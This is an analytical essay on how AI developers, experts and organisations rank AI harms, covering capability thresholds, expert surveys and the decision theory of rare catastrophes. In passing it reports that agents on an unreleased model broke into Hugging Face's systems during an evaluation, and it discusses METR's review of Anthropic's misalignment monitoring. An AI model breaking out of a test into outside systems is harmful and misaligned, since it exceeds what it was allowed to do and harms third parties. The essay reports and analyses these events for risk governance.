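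One technical reason is that a capability threshold suits harms that become possible when a model gets more powerful. Discrimination is usually a defect that a weak model can have as easily as a strong one, so it would make little sense to wait for a model to become "capable" of bias. A company could instead set a maximum error rate or a maximum difference between groups of applicants. Either limit would still be a threshold, and neither would require anyone to compare A with C.

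### When tests are inconclusive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, safeguards designed for models that could help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its announcement, explains that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The protections included classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and stronger security against theft of the model.

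OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, the company said that it could not rule out a Critical level. Experts watched Astra combine previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into a working attack, and OpenAI then confirmed the rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after taking the precaution.

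Canada's questionnaire treats a missing answer in the opposite way. But the developers are cautious only about harms already on the list. OpenAI's entry test keeps a harm off the list if nobody can measure it, whereas a capability already listed counts as present if nobody can measure it. Equal uncertainty about C and D can therefore bring safeguards for C while keeping D out of the framework.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also allows for uncertainty about the future. It is met if Anthropic's staff "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

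Acting on a forecast is sensible here because a company needs many months of data to observe that progress has doubled, and by then the faster models already exist. It also means that the company uses its own judgment to decide when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic made the statement in a document for investors, who may welcome news of accelerating progress, so the admission may also have benefited the company.

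Crossing the threshold also does not stop development. Anthropic's plans at this level include doing unusually ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical AI development work, systematically testing Claude's behaviour, and publishing risk reports with at least one outside reviewer.

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models' values.

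METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic expects in its policy that the case for safety may at first rest heavily on what models cannot do, and that other evidence will have to replace this as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that Anthropic has made little progress toward this. A low rating that depends on models being weak no longer holds once they improve, and the four-level or five-level scales of a risk matrix cannot record that.

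### What a company does at a threshold

For Critical capabilities, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Events in the summer of 2026 tested this requirement. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evidence about the abilities of Astra, another OpenAI model, followed within weeks.

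OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a longer one for its largest planned run. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls and put other work on hold. In its September account of Astra, OpenAI reports that it restarted the large run on 28 August. It released Astra six days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to selected users.

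The pause was partial and short, but expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. A yellow square in a risk matrix would probably not have had the same effect. The Hugging Face break-in that prompted the pause came nowhere near the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes. OpenAI treated it as evidence about worse events, though that definition would not have required it to.

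In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the old version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of that version dates from 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed that promise by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It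 may do so only if it announces the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but warns that others may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Under the new policy, Anthropic's risk reports are also to explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. This brings back a comparison that thresholds were supposed to avoid. The policy does not let one harm offset another, but a benefit such as a medical advance might now offset a chance of catastrophe.

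### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The invented company's risk matrix ranked C last, which illustrates the case for treating catastrophes separately. Under a threshold, the duty to prevent C stays the same however many leaks there are. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its high bar, which it says is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. A company that uses a threshold also doesn't need to put a price on a death, a refusal or a lost election.

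The drawback of this protection is that the entry test favours harms that arrive suddenly. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and dependence on it raises each user's risk of suicide by 1 in 50,000 a year. That would cause 2,000 extra deaths a year, ten times the expected toll of C. SB 53 would not count them as a catastrophe, because they don't arise from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severity might include them, but its last criterion could still exclude them, since the company could remedy the problem by changing the model. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the company would notice the problem or choose to fix it.

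*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that existential risk from AI can be decisive or accumulative. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as an uncontrollable AI system overpowering humanity. An accumulative risk grows out of smaller disruptions, none of which needs to look catastrophic when it happens. These disruptions, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic damage, weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society could have survived causes a collapse.

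If Kasirzadeh is right, the list leaves out some harms and also misses how those harms and the listed ones affect each other. If D made so many people distrust official advice that C would kill three million people instead of two million, C's expected deaths would rise from 200 a year to 300. D would cause the extra 100, but a framework that tests each danger separately would attribute them all to biology.

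Kasirzadeh's argument rests on a scenario and on ideas from the study of complex systems, so it shows how such a collapse could happen, not how probable it is. It is also somewhat hard to apply, because with enough imagination one can connect almost any harm to the fall of civilisation, and a developer that set thresholds for all of these harms would again have to rank them all.

Defenders of the short lists can add that slow harms leave time for correction. A company can change a chatbot when it notices that users are becoming dependent, but changing a model can't stop a pandemic that has already begun. This difference justifies a separate method for slow harms, but that method still needs a stated level at which the company must act. A single developer's monitoring also can't detect the combined damage from a thousand systems.

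### Thresholds stated as numbers

Capability thresholds do not state how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether they do. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), discusses stating the acceptable amount of risk directly. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

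The invented company could set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for C. If a test then showed that the assistant had the necessary capability, the first factor in the company's earlier three-step estimate would rise from 0.5 to 1:

P(harm) = 1 × 0.002 (chance of misuse) × 0.1 (chance that misuse succeeds) = 2 in 10,000

This is 20 times the limit, so the company could release the assistant only with safeguards that stop 95% of the misuse. A capability threshold would have shown only that some safeguards were necessary.

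The answer is only as good as the estimates behind it. If the chance of misuse were really 0.0002, stopping half of it would be enough. Nobody has good data on how often people try to start pandemics. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates become more reliable.

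Cybercrime is the most promising area for improving the estimates, because attacks are frequent and leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, use an AI model's test scores to make these estimates, and a simulation combines them, with their uncertainty. A similar model of C could be checked against far fewer past events.

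OpenAI's legal framework is also partly quantitative. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it includes risk estimates in its tiers for cyberattacks. It describes the tiers themselves in words.

Numerical limits would also make it possible to compare how a company treats different catastrophes. Suppose the invented company accepted a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of two million deaths, and a 1 in 100 chance of a cyberattack that cost $200 billion. The expected harm would be 20 deaths from the first and $2 billion in losses from the second, which is equivalent to about 140 deaths at the US regulatory value of a life. The company would therefore tolerate seven times as much expected harm from cyberattacks, and would have to justify the difference, perhaps by a special aversion to mass death.

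Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate ones to set such limits, since the public bears the risk. California's SB 53 sets part of such a limit. It fixes the size of a catastrophe but applies to any "foreseeable and material" risk of one, without a figure for the probability.

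## How experts and practitioners rank AI harms

Whichever method an organisation uses to rank harms, it relies on people's judgments. Evidence about those judgments comes from experts who rate harms, from organisations that report which harms worry them, and from what organisations do. Experts put weapons and concentrated power near the top, while companies mostly name wrong answers and hackers. It is harder to find out where companies put their staff and money.

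### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, at the University of Queensland and MIT, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks separately. Most earlier surveys asked about the danger of AI as a whole. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

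Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm was likely to be over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

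Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. With mitigation, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of these were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment).

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If a single disaster caused all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so concern about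 that one event can put both near the top of the list.

Mitigation changed the order of the harms as well as their levels. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems, fell from 17% to 7%, whereas weapons and cyberattacks fell only from 21% to 12%. Experts may think that races are easier to stop. They may also have assumed that companies making pragmatic efforts would already have slowed down, since Saeri and colleagues described the scenario briefly and left each expert to imagine the policies. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what any safeguard would cost or how well it would work, so a company deciding how to assign ten engineers would need more than this ranking of dangers.

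### Five risks with almost the same average

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, which is the sum of each level's number times its probability. The first three columns below show the five highest-ranked risks under business as usual. The last column shows the mean recalculated with the top level numbered 20 instead of 5, which raises each mean by 15 times the probability of catastrophe.

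| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Mean if the top level is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 6.7 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 6.0 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 6.6 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 6.2 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5.4 |

The means differ by at most 0.05 of a level, but the first risk is about 1.7 times as likely as the last to end in catastrophe. Stevens's warning about averaging ordinal data applies here, because giving the top level a different number moves competitive dynamics from a tie for first place to fourth, even though nobody's opinion about any risk has changed.

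Very different expectations can also have the same mean. One expert on discrimination gave 70 points to "substantial" harm and 30 to "severe", for a mean of 3.3 and no chance of catastrophe. A risk with a 57.5% chance of catastrophe and a 42.5% chance of negligible harm would also have a mean of 3.3, but few people would want a company to treat the two risks alike.

Ranking by the chance of catastrophe avoids the numbering problem but gives a different top five. AI misalignment, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%, would both move above false information. This method ignores everything below the top level, so a risk certain to kill 900,000 people would score zero. The estimates are also too imprecise to make even the widest gap in the table certain, because the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap. The safest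 reading is that experts consider all five risks very serious and that the study doesn't establish their order.

The count of 18 risks is also fragile. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a reference level, and they warn that small changes in the scale's anchors could move a risk across it. One expert thought that even with mitigation, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. That yearly figure falls between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels, but over the study's five-year period it adds up to $100 billion, the minimum for "catastrophic". An expert who overlooked the time period could easily choose the wrong level.

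(The project's website has a chart, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, that plots each risk by expected severity and by likelihood of significant harm. It looks like a risk matrix, but expected severity already includes likelihood, and both axes seem to come from the same 100 points, so a risk that is high on one will usually be high on the other.)

### What concerns experts most

All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a basic picture of the facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The top risk received only about twice that share, and nearly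 three quarters of the experts did not choose it.

The order also depends on how the list divides harms into entries. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and a single entry covering both might well have ranked first. For the invented company, this would have put D, the loss of trust in election information, above C, the biological attack.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by mean severity. The category includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be swayed by vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems likely here, because none of the scale's ten columns covers psychological harm. For example, someone who gives up their friends for a chatbot has suffered no injury,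 financial loss or breach of privacy.

The results of such a vote don't show whether experts chose a risk because it is severe, because it is likely, or because nobody else is working on it. The vote is still a useful check on the severity ratings because it doesn't require a common scale.

Experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Users and other members of the public got median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The highest responsibility ratings went to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This supports the objection that organisations shouldn't set their own risk tolerance because other people bear most of the harm. One expert disagreed about responsibility, arguing that if knife manufacturers had to answer for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives.

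### Who rated which risks

Restricting severity ratings to specialists makes them better informed, but it may also raise the estimates. People may go into a field because it already worries them, or grow more worried by working in it. The number of specialists also varied by risk, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Environmental harm, which had the fewest raters, was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation.

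Recruitment could have pushed the estimates the same way. The researchers invited 826 people from their database and through referrals, and 163 took part. Other experts nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, although MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, also mentions risk practitioners from banks and other large companies. Specialists also do not necessarily forecast well, and participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities for larger catastrophes.

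The study handled the risk to the welfare and rights of AI systems badly, as its authors admit. Forty-eight experts said they knew about the topic, but the lists of possible victims contained only people and institutions. When asked who was responsible for the risk, experts disagreed about whether the question meant harm to AI systems or to humans.

### Agreement between raters

Using different experts for different risks can also distort the ranking. If one group rates more harshly than another, its risks will rank higher for that reason alone. In studies where several people rate the same material, some raters are much harsher than others.

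*DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, had four people rate how harmful its prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.86 for the type of disability involved, 0.63 for harmfulness, and 0.43 to 0.56 for aspects of severity.

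A harsh rater is harsh about every harm, so harshness doesn't change the order when a team rates all its own harms. But it can distort comparisons between groups. A difference of two levels between raters is 40 times the gap between first and fifth place in the Delphi study. Averaging over dozens of experts evens out individual habits, but not a habit that most specialists in a field share. Saeri and colleagues could have tested for shared habits by giving every expert the same few invented incidents to rate.

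The near-perfect correlation also covers only harms in what a language model might write about disabled people, so the raters did not have to compare a stereotype with a leak or a death. Even within this narrow range, agreement was weak for some categories and lowest for pity and for "erasure", which had one of the highest average harm ratings. When raters disagreed about whether a case was harmful, a fifth person decided, and judged 57 of 143 disputed cases harmful. This raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%, so a stricter or more lenient fifth rater could have changed the result considerably.

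Rankings also depend on who the raters are. *DisaBench* cites a 2022 finding that people close to a social group see harms against that group as more severe. A risk committee with no disabled members might therefore rate harms against disabled people lower than a committee with several, and a common scale would not correct the difference.

People seem to agree more easily on what kind of harm has happened than on how bad it is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Coders independently classified a sample of 150 and reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm, but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases, the ones a company would most want to identify reliably.

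Some researchers now have a language model do the rating. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated the severity of 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts judged each dialogue harmful or not harmful. When any rating of 2 or more was counted as harmful, the experts agreed with the model in 78% to 87% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most cases are harmful. For example, two raters who each label 90% of cases harmful at random will agree 82% of the time.

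The experts in *MHSafeEval* never rated severity, so the test can't support the paper's conclusion that the model's severity scale captures clinically meaningful distinctions. They could agree with the model about which dialogues were harmful and still think that the dialogues it rated 3 were worse than those it rated 4. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a better comparison, treating the agreement between human raters as the ceiling for a model. But a model that reaches this ceiling has only learned to rate severity as people do, and people disagree about it.

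### What organisations say

The consulting firm McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on the broadest recent survey of organisations. People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations answered it between December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) publishes the detailed figures and notes that the survey did not cover China. The table shows 12 of the 15 risks.

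| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| The organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
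| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% |

The survey nearly reverses the experts' list of top concerns. The experts would put C and D first among the invented company's four risks. In the survey, the closest entries to C (national security and physical safety) and D (political stability) are all near the bottom, well below privacy (B) and fairness (A).

The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because the experts considered harm to the world while the organisations considered which risks were relevant to them. A retailer whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries can do little about biological attacks, so it is right to spend its time preventing wrong answers. If only a few companies make models that could help with such an attack, 7% may be a reasonable figure for physical safety.

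The low figure for D is more worrying. If a thousand systems together damaged an election, each company could still truthfully say its own effect on political stability was negligible. A survey that adds up such answers will rank the harm last no matter how large it gets.

The gap between concern and action also varies from risk to risk. McKinsey finds it especially large for intellectual property and privacy, but in Stanford HAI's figures it is largest for autonomous or unintended actions, at 15 percentage points. The gap is only 3 points for inaccuracy, perhaps because customers notice wrong answers and complain. The share of organisations working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71% in a year, while the share working on fairness fell from 29% to 22%.

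An earlier survey of individuals also found a preference for privacy over fairness. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) asked AI practitioners, online crowdworkers and a representative sample of Americans to choose between conflicting values. Across scenarios, most chose privacy over fairness, and safety over autonomy and transparency. They were split between fairness and performance, with practitioners choosing fairness more often than the public did. People preferred performance in a medical system and fairness in a banking one, which supports NIST's view that priorities depend on context.

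Other surveys mix harms with obstacles to managing them. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, asked nearly 600 leaders to choose their top three from 22 risks to the governance of digital technologies. According to IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), the most common choice was politicians giving governance less priority (24%), followed by AI making other bad outcomes more likely or worse (23%), and 20% chose a lack of budget and resources. MoneyAge's *Financial firms urged to balance AI benefits against growing risks* reports a similar mix among 78 senior finance professionals and observers, whose biggest concerns were cyber threats, misleading outputs and skills gaps. A skills gap does no harm by itself but makes other harms more likely, so ranking it against a cyberattack mixes contributing factors with harms.

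### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing called a 10-K. A false or incomplete filing can lead to lawsuits or criminal charges, so companies have more reason to be careful in a 10-K than in a survey. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

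The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies' filings and sorted them by type of risk. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on risks to society and 2 on reputation. None of the 50 companies mentioned environmental damage from AI, job losses to AI, dangerous capabilities or the pollution of the information ecosystem. Three of these four risks closely match ones that the Delphi experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.

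The 50 included Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind publishes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The same corporate group can therefore treat a danger as a reason to hold back a model in one document and leave it out of another, as we would expect from Chang's point about covering considerations. The safety framework concerns severe harm to the public, while a 10-K concerns harm to the company and its investors, so a company could be honest in both.

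The filings do not show a company's whole view of AI risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the large technology firms often blamed societal risks on misuse by other people and rarely acknowledged their own part in them. Much of the language was also vague enough to fit any company.

### What organisations do

The survey figures on mitigation are still only what organisations report about themselves. They also count every organisation equally, so a company that ran one bias test last year may count the same as one with 50 people working on bias, if both say that they actively mitigate unfairness.

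Companies do not divide their responsible AI budgets by harm, which limits what the budgets show about priorities. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. That spending covers staff, technical systems and legal services, but the figure does not separate privacy from fairness. The department in charge of AI governance may offer a clue to which harms get attention, since a security team will probably notice a possible leak sooner than a biased hiring tool. Information security was the most common primary owner, at 21% of organisations, while internal audit and ethics teams had the job at 5%.

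Interviews give a closer view of how companies assess risk. BSI, the UK's national standards body, interviewed early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001. AI Standards Hub, which published the findings, puts the number at 16 interviews, with compliance officers, security managers, engineers and technical advisers. Adams, in *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, lists six risks that these organisations wanted to control:

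- bias from training data
- systems whose workings nobody can explain
- blind trust in a system's outputs
- false statements presented as fact
- unclear ownership of data
- staff who enter confidential information into AI tools

The list is unranked and mixes harms with causes. Bias could hurt an applicant and mishandling confidential data could hurt the company, but blind trust makes other mistakes more damaging. In another post, AI Standards Hub reports that organisations also worried that AI failures would damage their reputation.

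Adopters found it hard to quantify risks, partly because the consequences for customers or society were not immediately clear. Some set up committees or working groups to judge the risks, and many ran pilots before releasing a product. A pilot could reveal how often a hiring tool makes mistakes, but little about how a chatbot affects an election. Many had not yet introduced controls, and few had set up monitoring beyond their existing procedures.

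Some organisations that already had controls for information security or product quality suggested updating them, because new ones would cost much more. This is sensible but affects the ranking. A leak of records fits an existing security process, so the company can deal with it cheaply and soon, but discrimination and lost trust in elections fit no such process and may have to wait, even if everyone there thinks they are worse. Adams does not report any adopter comparing one kind of harm with another, so the interviews can't show whether anyone noticed this effect. BSI also sells certification and training, which gives it a reason to present the standard as useful.

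Researchers have rarely observed practitioners as they rank AI harms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Most of this research therefore relies on what practitioners remember and choose to report. An engineer might sincerely recall that the team put fairness first when an observer would have seen it spend far more time on security.

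About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown and companies use more toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lack training and support, and the tools rarely suit a particular product. They call for more long-term and ethnographic research inside organisations.

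Researchers could test impact assessments by giving 20 teams the same description of a system and the same form, then comparing the harms each team lists and the order it puts them in. If the orders differed widely, that would suggest the form has little effect on the ranking. Repeating the test with a different form would show how much the order depends on the form and how much on the people filling it in.

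Companies' risk registers, which list their risks with ratings and planned responses, would be better evidence of priorities than any survey, especially if read alongside the companies' budgets. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require companies to publish their registers. The Canadian government does publish its assessments, but they score AI systems and don't rank harms.

For its 2026 report, Stanford HAI compared the published test results of seven leading models from different companies. Nearly all the developers reported scores on the standard tests of ability, but most entries for tests of fairness, security and truthfulness were blank. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the nine responsible AI tests. Stanford HAI cautions that companies also run internal tests that they don't publish. A developer may therefore have tested for a harm even where the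 entry is blank, and outsiders can't use the published results to compare how much attention each harm received.

Among papers at six major AI conferences in 2025, Stanford HAI counted 641 on security and safety, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and 248 on privacy, with some papers counted more than once. Privacy had the fewest, although companies rate it well above fairness. These counts are a poor measure of how severe researchers think each harm is, because they also depend on which problems are easy to study and who funds the work.

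A developer may rank harms without meaning to. According to Stanford HAI, recent studies have found that training a model to be more private can make it less fair, and training it to be safer can make it less accurate. Stanford HAI finds no framework for making these trade-offs. A developer that accepts a less fair model in return for a more private one has put privacy ahead of fairness, and the training settings may be the only record of that decision.

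## Are rare catastrophes ranked too low or too high?

The invented company's risk matrix ranked C, help with a biological attack, last, while the UN's severity-first rule put it at the top. People who work on AI risk disagree in a similar way. Some think organisations neglect catastrophes because none has happened yet. Others think talk of catastrophe exaggerates remote dangers and draws attention away from people AI already harms. Judging either complaint requires a benchmark, because a rank can be too low or too high only relative to a correct one.

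### What would count as evidence

Expected harm is the obvious benchmark. At the company's own prices, A (biased screening) costs $180 million a year and B (the leak) costs $40 million. If C happened, it would cost about $28 trillion at the US regulatory value of a life. C belongs first if its annual probability is above roughly 1 in 160,000, and last if it is below roughly 1 in 710,000. The team estimated 1 in 10,000, so by this benchmark the matrix ranked C far too low. If the true figure were 1 in a million, ranking by severity first would place C too high.

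Two people who disagree about C's rank may therefore disagree about its probability, its size, or the rule for combining them. Evidence can help with the first two, but they need an argument to settle the rule.

Evidence about the probability of a single rare event is very weak. Suppose one group puts the annual chance of an attack like C at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. A century without an attack has a 99% chance if the first group is right and a 90% chance if the second is, so it would hardly favour either. Estimates for many rare risks are easier to test together, because a government that lists 200 unrelated risks, each with a 1% chance per year, should see about two of them happen in a typical year.

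A lack of recorded incidents is easy to misread for the same reason. NIST suggests estimating likelihood partly from past uses and incident reports, and nobody has reported an AI-assisted pandemic. But chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. Even if the annual chance of such a pandemic were 50%, there would still be about a 6% chance of four years without one. An organisation that assumes there is no risk because there have been no incidents will rank C too low, whatever the true figure is.

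### Fat tails

Expected harm is itself a disputed benchmark, partly because it can depend on events larger than any on record. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they are unsure how wide the range of possible warming is.
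2. Once they allow for that uncertainty, the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. In a standard economic model, the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.
4. If the loss grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss is infinite.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman did not recommend that. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of such a risk depends heavily on assumptions about the extremes, where there are hardly any data.

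The same thing can happen with deaths, without any infinities. Suppose each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack only three times rarer, which is close to the pattern Aaron Clauset (2018) found in wars between states. Attacks that kill 10 to 100 million people then contribute more than three times as much expected harm as attacks that kill 1 to 10 million. The company's team would have left out most of the expected harm by writing "2 million deaths" for C. If each tenfold increase made an attack 30 times rarer, the largest attacks would add little to the expected harm.

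William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the loss has no upper limit. Deaths from an attack are limited by the size of the population. The theorem also doesn't show that spending would reduce the risk, and a society can't spend almost everything on the climate, asteroids and engineered diseases at the same time.

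These replies remove the infinity, but the expected harm of C can still depend mostly on outcomes that nobody has data on. A team that reports one figure for C should at least state what death toll it assumed and how a toll ten times higher would affect the ranking.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Ranking by expected harm also gives strange results when the probability is tiny. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than the money. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make up for it. If Pascal maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

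Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks even the smallest chance of a prize above any modest certain benefit, provided the prize is large enough. A risk team that followed such a theory would spend its whole budget on the scenario with the largest imaginable death toll, however unlikely.

A simple reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which such men ignored. C is exactly at that cut-off. But a cut-off has the same weakness as a matrix score, because a team could split C into ten routes, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, and ignore them all.

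Another reply is to cap the badness assigned to any outcome. This stops the mugger, but it makes the team almost indifferent between a catastrophe near the cap and one a thousand times larger.

Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), accept the uncomfortable conclusion that a tiny chance of a vast benefit can be better than a certain, smaller one, because rejecting it also has implications that are hard to accept. In one argument, a person swaps a certain benefit for a 99% chance of something vastly better, which seems reasonable. Each further swap cuts the remaining probability by 1% and increases the prize enormously, which seems just as reasonable. After about 917 swaps, the chance of winning anything is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who still prefers the first benefit to the last gamble has to reject one of the swaps, or deny that a series of improvements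 adds up to an improvement.

This debate matters less for C than people sometimes suggest. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is close to an American's yearly chance of dying in a road crash, and few people think it is fanatical to wear a seat belt. C can also be investigated, since a biologist can describe the steps of an attack and test whether a model helps with them, while Pascal's mugger offers no evidence. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues ranked a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths above C. The objection is much stronger against a risk that remote, and the choice of theory determines where it ranks.

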